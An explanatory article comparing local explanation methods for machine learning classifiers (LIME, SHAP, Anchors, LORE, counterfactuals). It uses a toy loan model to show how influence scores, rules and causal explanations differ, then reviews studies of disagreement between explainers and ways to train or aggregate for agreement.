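# Choosing an explanation method for a given dataset and model: influence scores, rules and causal explanations

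## What do influence scores, rules and causal explanations each say about a prediction?

An explanation of a machine learning model's prediction is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the model gave that output for a particular input. The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, functions that take a description of a case, such as a loan application, and return a class, such as "grant" or "refuse". A learning algorithm finds such a function by searching a large family of functions for one that makes few errors on past cases with known answers. Freiesleben (2022) observes in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* that this search selects parameter values for predictive performance, at the expense of interpretability. A neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees can therefore predict well and still leave its owners unable to tell an applicant why she did not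 get the loan.

Post-hoc explanation methods are applied to a model that has already been trained. Many are model-agnostic, meaning they need only submit inputs and observe outputs, so the same method works on a neural network and a random forest. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as how the average predicted risk of a stroke rises with age, while a local explanation covers the prediction for a single input. The two can differ because a feature that matters a great deal on average may have no effect on the prediction for a particular person, or vice versa. The methods described below (LIME, SHAP, Anchors, LORE and counterfactuals) are all local. The evidence for choosing among them comes mostly from classifiers on tabular data (rows of named features), with some from text.

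In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) sort explanations by form into feature importances, rules and counterfactuals. A feature-influence explanation gives each input feature a signed score for how far it pushed this one prediction up or down. "Influence" here refers to features, but a separate line of research uses the same word for the effect of individual training examples. A rule-based explanation is an if-then condition on a few features under which the model always or nearly always gives the same prediction. A causal explanation describes what would happen to the outcome if someone intervened to change something. Counterfactuals belong to this last family, with a qualification about what the intervention changes.

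A toy loan model shows how the three kinds of explanation differ. It uses three yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, and grants a loan if the applicant has an income AND (savings OR a guarantor). All eight combinations of features are equally likely, and three of them lead to a loan. The prediction to explain is the loan granted to an applicant who has all three features.

### Influence scores: LIME and SHAP

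LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The idea is to imitate the complex model near one input with a surrogate, a model simple enough to read. LIME begins by describing the input as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a document. It then switches off random subsets of these components, thousands of times over, and queries the model on each altered version. Every altered version *z* gets a weight according to its distance *D* from the original *x*, usually exp(−*D*²/σ²), so that close neighbours count for more. Finally LIME picks a handful of features and fits a linear function *g* that minimises the weighted squared error

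$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where *f* is the model, π the weight and *z′* the present-or-absent description of *z*. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues computed influence scores for a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

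With equal weight on all eight inputs, the best linear fit to the toy lender is −1/4 + 3/4 × income + 1/4 × savings + 1/4 × guarantor. If each changed feature halves a neighbour's weight, the three coefficients become 8/9, 2/9 and 2/9. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, income's coefficient approaches 1 and the other two approach 0, because removing only savings or only the guarantor doesn't change this applicant's outcome. A LIME score is therefore a slope over a neighbourhood, and whoever sets σ chooses how large that neighbourhood is. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

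SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a different question: how should one divide the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the answer from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players. For any coalition *S* of features, let *v*(*S*) be the average prediction when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The score of feature *j* is then

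$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

with *F* the set of all features. The bracket is what *j* adds when it joins coalition *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*, so the formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds.

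For the toy lender, *v* of the empty coalition is 3/8, the share of inputs that get a loan. Knowing that the applicant has an income raises the average to 3/4. Knowing only about her savings, or only about her guarantor, raises it to 1/2, and so does knowing about both of these together. Income with either of the others gives 1. There are six orderings:

| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Savings adds | Guarantor adds |
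|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, guarantor | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, savings | 3/8 | 0 | 2/8 |
| savings, income, guarantor | 4/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| savings, guarantor, income | 4/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, savings | 4/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| guarantor, savings, income | 4/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

The scores sum to 15/24, or 5/8, which is the difference between the baseline of 3/8 and the prediction of 1. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other requirements: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change in the model leaves that feature's contribution the same or larger. LIME's usual weights do not satisfy all three requirements, but a version called Kernel SHAP uses weights that do, so its regression returns Shapley values.

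The phrase "the rest vary" is still ambiguous. The toy lender's features are independent, so it makes no difference how they vary. In real data, income and savings are correlated, and one must decide whether to adjust the savings values used in the average to match the known income. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with this adjustment (a conditional expectation) but approximated it without (a marginal expectation). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right definition. Their example is a model that copies its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the ignored input a score of 1/4, and the marginal version gives it 0. The marginal version is better if the scores are meant to describe what the model uses. Günther,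 Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, adopt the marginal version as the one in wide use.

### Rules: Anchors and LORE

A rule shows the applicant which other people would get the same answer, which a score of 11/24 does not. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a condition that holds for the input and under which the model's prediction stays the same with high probability, even when other features change. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the stated prediction, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The user sets a minimum precision, 0.95 in the paper's experiments, and the algorithm looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach it.

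The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to everybody, and adds one condition at a time. To estimate a candidate rule's precision, it holds the rule's features fixed, draws the remaining features from data and queries the model. Since there may be many candidates, a bandit algorithm (a procedure for dividing trials among uncertain options) directs the queries to those whose ranking is still in doubt. At each step the search keeps several of the best candidates, ten in the paper, so that it can recover from one poor early choice.

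For the toy lender, the empty rule has precision 3/8. Adding "has an income" raises that to 3/4, while adding "has savings" or "has a guarantor" raises it only to 1/2. None of these rules is precise enough, but two extensions of the income rule are: income and savings, or income and guarantor. Each has precision 1 and coverage 1/4, and removing either condition brings its precision below 1. Anchors returns a single rule, and because the two tie on coverage, it returns whichever its search finds first. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that many methods of this type find only one minimal set of features even where several exist. One exception returns several sets that share no features, so it would also miss the second loan rule, because both rules include income.

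The guarantee is statistical, so some rules can miss the required precision. When Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, ran Anchors on 100 applicants from a German credit dataset with a required precision of 0.9, the rules for 14% of them fell short. Rules also grow long close to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom an income classifier predicts to earn above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor has nine conditions, and we learn little from it except that he is a borderline case. They suggest that LIME may work better in such cases.

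*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), which extracts rules from a surrogate model. A genetic algorithm generates neighbours of the input by repeatedly recombining and mutating candidates and keeping the best. It aims half of them at the input's predicted class and half at the other class. LORE then fits a small decision tree to these neighbours. The input's path down the tree becomes the rule, and the paths to the opposite class that require the fewest changes become counterfactual rules. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule is that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000 are refused. Under the counterfactual rules, the applicant would get a loan if they were over 25 and asked for no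 more than 5,000, or if they had a clerk's job and a car.

Anchors and LORE produce rules that look alike, but Anchors estimates a rule's precision on the model itself, while LORE reads its rule off a surrogate tree. LORE's rule therefore holds for the model only to the extent that the tree imitates the model well. A surrogate's adherence, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model.

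### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed leaving the model's logic aside and telling people what would have changed the answer. Their standard case is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who does not get a loan and would have got one with £45,000. To compute such a statement, one holds the trained model fixed and searches for an altered input *x′* that brings the output to the desired value *y′* while staying as close as possible to the original:

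$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The multiplier λ increases until the output is close enough to the target. The distance *d* needs the most careful choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest summing the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features.

In one example, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using the plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. Using the scaled distance kept the grade average the same and raised the exam score to 34.9.

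For the toy applicant, the closest counterfactual removes only her income, which changes the model's decision to a refusal. Removing both her savings and her guarantor would also lead to a refusal, but that takes two changes. The closest counterfactual therefore leaves savings unchanged, although the model does use them. Wachter and colleagues warn against inferring that a feature is irrelevant because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

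### Sufficient and necessary features

Rules and counterfactuals draw on the logical distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions. Features are sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. They are necessary if changing them while the rest stay fixed can change the prediction. For the applicant, income and savings are together sufficient, and so are income and a guarantor. Income is necessary. Savings alone are not necessary, because income and the guarantor are sufficient without them, but savings and the guarantor are necessary as a pair.

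Watson and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity as probabilities. The sufficiency of a condition *c* for an outcome *y* is the probability of *y* given *c*, and its necessity is the probability of *c* given *y*. Over the eight equally likely inputs, having an income has sufficiency 3/4 and necessity 1 for a loan. The rule "income and savings" has sufficiency 1 and necessity 2/3, since one of the three inputs that lead to a loan has a guarantor but no savings. The two rules together cover every input that leads to a loan, so their joint necessity is 1.

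In this framework, anchors, Shapley values and counterfactuals can all be described in terms of sufficiency. An anchor's precision is its probability of sufficiency. The quantity *v*(*S*) in the Shapley formula is the sufficiency of holding the features in *S* fixed, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount of sufficiency it adds to a coalition. A counterfactual is the smallest change sufficient for the opposite outcome. The methods' outputs are still not interchangeable. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets aim at two different true explanations, even for trivial models. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) finds that sufficiency and necessity are each incomplete as explanations and complement each other.

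### Causes inside the model and causes in the world

"If the applicant had had no income, the model would have refused" is a causal claim about the model. It is a safe claim because anyone with access to the model can test it by changing that input and checking the output, without knowing anything about the outside world. Janzing and colleagues stress that the inputs cause the output in this technical sense even when, in the real world, the thing predicted causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

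"If she lost her job, she would be refused" is a claim about the world, where losing her job might also drain her savings and make her guarantor reconsider. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals use no causal model and treat the features as independent. They argue that a person can still use the result to check her data for errors, and that accurate causal models are hard to build and to convey. The term "counterfactual" adds to the confusion. Watson and colleagues note that in this literature it means any input with a different outcome, whereas in the study of causation it refers to what would have happened under an intervention.

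The distinction matters most for recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), this gap exists because an explanation requires knowing only how the inputs relate to the prediction, while a recommendation also requires knowing the causal relations among the inputs.

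Watson and colleagues use the example of a 23-year-old whom a model turned down on the German credit data. When they treated the features as independent, the age-related changes that could flip the decision required him to be either 34 with a different savings status or 65 and a homeowner. When they used a causal graph to include each change's effects on other features, turning 24 could be enough. They assumed the graph and its equations for the example, and a different graph could have produced different advice. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses this kind of intervention to compute influence scores.

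Freiesleben also distinguishes changing a prediction from changing the outcome it predicts. A patient may find an action that lowers her predicted risk of a stroke without changing her actual risk. He describes four kinds of explanation, by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon and whether they are associative or causal. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features the model associated with it. An insurer worried about customers gaming the system needs to know how changing the inputs changes the output. A scientist looking for predictors of stroke wants to know the associations in the phenomenon, and a patient who wants to become healthier needs to know its causes.

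### The choice for a practitioner

The toy applicant now has several correct answers to her question. Income contributed 11/24 and the other two features 2/24 each. Anyone with an income and savings gets the loan, as does anyone with an income and a guarantor. Without her income, she would not get the loan. A person who receives only one of these answers will form a different picture of the lender depending on which one it is.

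With a real dataset and model, any of these explanations may be unreliable, because the linear surrogate may fit badly, the rule may cover almost nobody, or the causal graph may be guesswork. Günther and colleagues cite findings that the available algorithms often give widely different results, and Bobek and Nalepa caution that combining several of them can produce contradictions. Lundberg and Lee remarked in 2017 that it was often unclear when one method is preferable to another. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested measuring how faithfully each family of explanations fits the model around the input and choosing the family accordingly, but they left this for future work. Delaunay (2024) took up the problem in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* and concludes that no single technique adapts to all data and all users. A practitioner therefore has to choose for the case at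 hand, and needs to know what the recipient wants to do with the explanation and have a way to check whether a few weights or a short rule can describe the model near that input.

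## How often do feature-influence methods agree with one another?

LIME and SHAP agree about the toy lender, with both ranking income first and savings and the guarantor tied. On real models they often disagree. Much of the work that measures how often this happens uses definitions from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), who began by asking people who use these methods what they would call a disagreement.

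### What practitioners count as disagreement

The 25 data scientists interviewed worked for US technology and financial companies and used LIME, SHAP or similar methods every day. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. For 21 of them, the most important part of an explanation was its set of top features, usually the first five to ten, so they considered two explanations with different sets to be in disagreement. Opposite signs were a disagreement for 19, such as when a bankruptcy pushes towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. A different order among the top features was a disagreement for 18, and 16 looked at the order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score. Almost nobody compared the raw numbers, and 24 of the 25 pointed out that a LIME coefficient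 and a Shapley value are not on the same scale.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the *k* features with the largest scores, whatever their sign. The other two apply to any set of features the user cares about. Suppose a model has just four features, and two methods give these top-three lists for one prediction:

- List A: income (+), debt (−), age (+)
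- List B: debt (−), income (+), tenure (+)

Tenure then comes fourth for the first method and age fourth for the second.

| Measure | Definition | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Number of features on both lists, divided by *k* | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only shared features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only shared features in the same position | 0 |
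| Signed rank agreement | The same, counting only shared features with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 4/6 |

With *n* features and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here income swaps places with debt, and age with tenure, so every feature moves by one place and the coefficient is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

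Feature agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many features the model has. If it has *d* features, two random lists of length *k* will have a feature agreement of *k*/*d* on average. Some overlap may also be unavoidable. Any two lists of three features chosen from the same four share at least two, so the 2/3 in the example is the lowest possible value.

### The comparison of 2022

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and, by the paper's count, eight models. Two of the datasets are tabular. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether a commercial risk score rates them high or low. German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees on each tabular dataset. They also used an image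 classifier, ResNet-18, and a recurrent neural network that sorts news sentences by topic.

Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, the comparison included four methods that need the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Vanilla Gradient reports that rate, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies it by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a reference input to the actual one and, in its standard form, multiplies the average by the difference in the feature's value between the two inputs. Tree models have no usable gradient, so the team used only LIME and KernelSHAP on them. They raised the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably, and computed exact Shapley values for COMPAS, so sampling error is not the main reason for the disagreements.

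For the neural network on COMPAS, with *k* = 5, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other four measures. However, feature agreement would average 0.71 even for random lists, because any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three. Rank agreement fell as *k* grew. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning one method's order was closer to the reverse of the other's than to a match.

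On COMPAS, Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This can happen without any error. For the linear model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the point (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks *x*₁ first, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero both give (2, 5), which ranks *x*₂ first. The first pair measures the effect of a unit change in each feature, and the second measures how much each feature contributes compared with zero.

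Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, which Krishna and colleagues tentatively attribute to German Credit's larger number of features. On both datasets, disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, while the two tree models showed similar levels. Two tabular datasets are too few to establish which properties of a dataset affect disagreement.

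On the news sentences, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. Agreement can depend as much on how finely the input is divided as on which methods are compared. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when the features were whole regions, with feature agreement of 0.95, sign agreement of 0.92, rank agreement of 0.85 and rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

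### How people choose when methods conflict

The work ended with an online study of how people resolve such conflicts. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one place and 25 in another, about half of them from universities. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. For every pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best, but participants still answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

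When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons depends on checking the explanation against the model.

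Of the 14 participants who said they had met disagreements between explanations in their own work, 12 (86%) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite algorithm or the best-documented package, and five had no method ("there is no clear answer to me", one wrote). The remaining two would measure faithfulness, the degree to which the named features are those the model in fact uses. The sample is small, but the result points to a gap in practice. That gap also leaves room for abuse. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that someone who wants to justify an unfair decision can choose whichever explanation serves that purpose.

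### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, measured feature agreement at *k* = 4 on two medical datasets, using a logistic regression for Diabetes and a random forest for Heart. They compared LIME and SHAP with two methods that derive influence scores from counterfactuals: DiCE, an existing library, and their own method, CID. CID generates altered inputs and gives a feature a high score if its values differ greatly between the inputs that change the prediction and those that don't.

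| Pair of methods | Diabetes | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| LIME and DiCE | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SHAP and DiCE | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| CID and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| CID and LIME | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| CID and DiCE | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The Diabetes dataset has eight features, so random lists of four would score 0.5. SHAP and LIME score well above that, and CID agrees with the others about as often as a random list would.

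Two methods can agree on which features matter but rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the global top-ten lists of SHAP and LIME for a credit-risk model shared eight features, where random lists from the model's seventeen features would share about six. The two methods' rankings of those eight were only loosely related, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 0.43, which was not statistically significant. Home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP.

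Closely related methods agree much more. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) splits a model's output into the effects of single features and of combinations, and compares the resulting global rankings with those of three SHAP variants. The rank correlations, averaged over five tabular datasets, were between 0.91 and 0.93. However, these rankings average importance over many inputs, which can hide disagreements about single predictions.

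A single method can also give different results when it is rerun. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces some of the variation in SHAP scores to the explainer's own random sampling, including the choice of background cases that stand in for missing features. It finds that this source tends to matter more on larger datasets, and differences between retrained models more on smaller ones. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical features into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data, although the top three features stayed in place throughout. A difference between a single LIME run and a single SHAP run may therefore be noise, so it is worth rerunning each method first to see how much it varies.

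Even after noise is removed, two methods may disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods define importance differently. They ask researchers to report those definitions, including what replaces a missing feature and which neighbourhood counts as local. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise attributes disagreement to two choices: how a method divides the credit for an interaction between features, and whether it accounts for correlations between features. To reduce the disagreement, it splits the data into regions where these choices make little difference. In the toy lender example, the model reduces to income AND savings for applicants with no guarantor and to income alone for those with one, so the second region has no interaction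 to divide.

### Training a model so that its explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, proposed changing the model instead of the explanations. Their training method, PEAR, rewards a neural network for accuracy and also for the similarity between two explanations of each prediction. The quantity to minimise is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\bigl[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr],$$

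where ℓ is the usual prediction error, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two explanations, *s* is their rank correlation and *p* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of their scores. (The paper prints a plus sign before the correlations, but the aim is to raise them.) Setting λ higher gives agreement more weight. Both correlations are there because scores can be nearly proportional and still rank small features differently, or rank all features alike and differ widely in size.

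Training used Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients because gradient descent requires the explanations to be differentiable. On the California Housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on unseen cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 79%.

At λ = 0.5 and the team's preferred μ of 0.75, accuracy fell slightly, from 81.3% to 80.1% on the Electricity data and from 84.9% to 83.2% on California Housing, and hardly at all on Bank Marketing. A linear model scored 73.3%, 81.5% and 74.4% on the same three datasets. A network less accurate than the linear model would be pointless, because one could read the linear model directly. On California Housing, one setting, which used only the Pearson correlation, scored 80.3%, below the linear model.

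Part of the gain comes from simpler, more linear models. If the gradient at a point matches the average gradient along a path to it, the function is close to linear there, and the trained networks became more linear as λ rose. But linearity does not explain the whole gain, because stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, made the networks about as linear and barely improved agreement. PEAR also does not help explain a model already in use, since it produces a different model with different reasons for its predictions.

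### Combining several explainers

When the model is fixed, one can merge the explanations from different methods. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) first converts each method's scores to ranks to remove differences of scale. It then averages the ranks, weighting each method by its average agreement with the other methods on that case. One version measures agreement by the overlap of top features. Another finds the cases whose explanations are nearest to this case's under one method, and checks whether they are also near under the other.

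Pirie and colleagues tested the merged ranks on eight datasets by using them as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor, reasoning that good weights should help it predict. AGREE did no better than a plain average of the ranks for global explanations, but it matched or beat that average on seven of the eight datasets for local ones. The test is indirect because it measures how well the weighted features predict the labels in the data, and the neural network being explained may have relied on other features.

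There is a mathematical reason to expect averaging to help. Suppose an ideal explanation *t* exists and φ̄ is the average of several explanations φᵢ with weights ωᵢ that sum to 1. Then

$$\lVert\bar\phi-t\rVert^2=\sum_i\omega_i\lVert\phi_i-t\rVert^2-\sum_i\omega_i\lVert\phi_i-\bar\phi\rVert^2 .$$

The error of an averaged explanation equals the average error of the individual explanations minus their spread around the mean. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) proves a result of this kind for a family of quality measures. This guarantees only that the merged explanation is at least as good as the individual explanations are on average. If the right score is 1 and two methods give 1.1 and 2, their mean of 1.55 is more accurate than 2 but much less accurate than 1.1.

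Merging several methods can give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues merged the output of ten methods for image classifiers. On ImageNet, the best single method scored 0.34 on a masking test where lower is better, and a simple average of all ten scored 0.37. The Borda count, which adds up each item's positions in the rankings, scored 0.35. It improved to 0.31 when they merged only a few top explanations, chosen so that the rankings varied around the consensus in the way the Borda count assumes. It is not yet known whether such filtering works as well on tabular data.

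The formula used to merge scores also affects the result. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, built six synthetic tabular datasets in which three or four known features determine the outcome and the rest are noise. The geometric mean failed because a single zero makes a feature's merged score zero, and it can't handle negative scores. Counting votes for top features worked well except where a model had trained badly. Their own formula, which rescales all scores to between 0 and 1 and gives little weight to low-confidence predictions, found all the expected features on four of the six datasets. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) instead excludes LIME and SHAP from its ensemble because their scores were unstable.

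### Agreement and correctness

PEAR and AGREE both treat agreement as something to increase or reward, but methods can also agree because they share a flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, some of which no real person could match. Suppose a lender's model used race for realistic applicants and ignored it for impossible ones. If most of the queries described impossible applicants, both methods would agree on a misleadingly low score for race. Averaging would not correct this, because when all the explanations are identical, their spread is zero and the average keeps all of their common error.

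Conti and colleagues' results suggest that the method that agrees least with the others can give the better explanation. They replaced each prediction's top features with average values, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. On Diabetes, the mean fall was 0.54 for CID, which agreed least with the others, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for DiCE, SHAP and LIME. On Heart, CID and LIME tied for first. This evidence is limited. The margin of error on CID's Diabetes score is 0.26, and only the order of the Heart scores is usable, because they exceed 1, which is impossible for an average fall in probability. Still, a rule like AGREE's would have given CID the least weight, because its average agreement with the other three methods on Diabetes is 0.52, against 0.69 for both SHAP and LIME.

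Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable. They offer it as a sanity check, because when methods agree, the practitioner's choice of method matters less. To test whether PEAR had made the methods agree on meaningless explanations, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one of these appeared in an explanation's top five. With random rankings, this would happen over 98% of the time. For LIME on Electricity, it happened 11.8% of the time with ordinary training and 9.1% with PEAR. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, the rate fell from 43.1% to 0.1% with PEAR, but for SHAP on California Housing it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The test rules out explanations that are no better than random, but it can't show whether the real features are in the right order.

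Others defend agreement as evidence about the model. *EXCODER* (2026), on time series, argues that high agreement suggests the features are influential and not artefacts of one technique. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign of robustness, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely before acting on a prediction. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are prone to different errors. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so a match between them mostly confirms that the calculation is correct, whereas a match between LIME and a gradient method is less likely to come from a shared error. Disagreement is more conclusive when two methods estimate the same quantity and differ by more than their own noise, because at least one of them must then be wrong.

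## Can influence scores and rules differ when both are correct?

Scores and rules measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong. In the toy loan example, savings and the guarantor have the same Shapley value, 2/24. If a rule search finds "income and savings" first, it returns that rule and leaves out the guarantor. The closest counterfactual changes only the applicant's income. All three explanations come from the model's complete list of eight inputs, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

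### Two true explanations of one prediction

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, make the same point with an invented model that scores film reviews. The model looks for three phrases in order and returns the score for the first one it finds: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". If it finds none, it returns 0. One review contains both "nice" and "very good", so it scores 0.9. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that gives the same output on its own and from which no word can be dropped. Here it consists of "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The value for "nice" is about three times the value for "very", although "nice" isn't in the subset.

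Both explanations are accurate. The phrase "very good" determines the output whether or not "nice" is there. But if "good" is deleted, the model uses "nice" and returns 0.7, because "very" alone contributes nothing. The Shapley formula averages over such shortened reviews, so "nice" gets some credit. Camburu and colleagues describe the Shapley value as an average over a neighbourhood of the input, and the minimal subset as what is decisive for the input itself. For a review with only one of the three phrases, the two explanations identify the same words.

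Influence scores and rules can each miss something that the other shows. For a review containing "good" and "nice" but not "very", the Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.4, which don't show whether the model needs both words. The minimal subset is "nice", so the model needs only that word. Rules can miss something too. Another model adds up the sentiments in a beer review, with +1 for an amazing appearance, +0.6 for a good smell and −0.6 for a bad taste, giving a total of 1. The minimal subset is "amazing" and "appearance", which leaves out the smell and taste because they cancel out. The Shapley values do include both, but they don't make the cancellation obvious.

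Deleting words can also distort the scores. Another of the invented models rates only a beer's smell and attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", because deleting "Tastes" leaves "horrible" attached to the smell.

Intuition doesn't settle which kind of explanation is right. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide a team's winnings among three players who had scored 5, 4 and 0. The winnings were 5, equal to the best individual score. The most common answer was 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. When a function returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Camburu and colleagues leave the choice to the user and suggest that showing both explanations may help.

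### Rules and counterfactuals determine each other

Rules and counterfactuals are much more closely related. A sufficient or necessary set of features is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. The loan applicant has two minimal sufficient sets, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, which are her rules. She also has two minimal necessary sets, {income} and {savings, guarantor}, the features that her simplest counterfactuals change.

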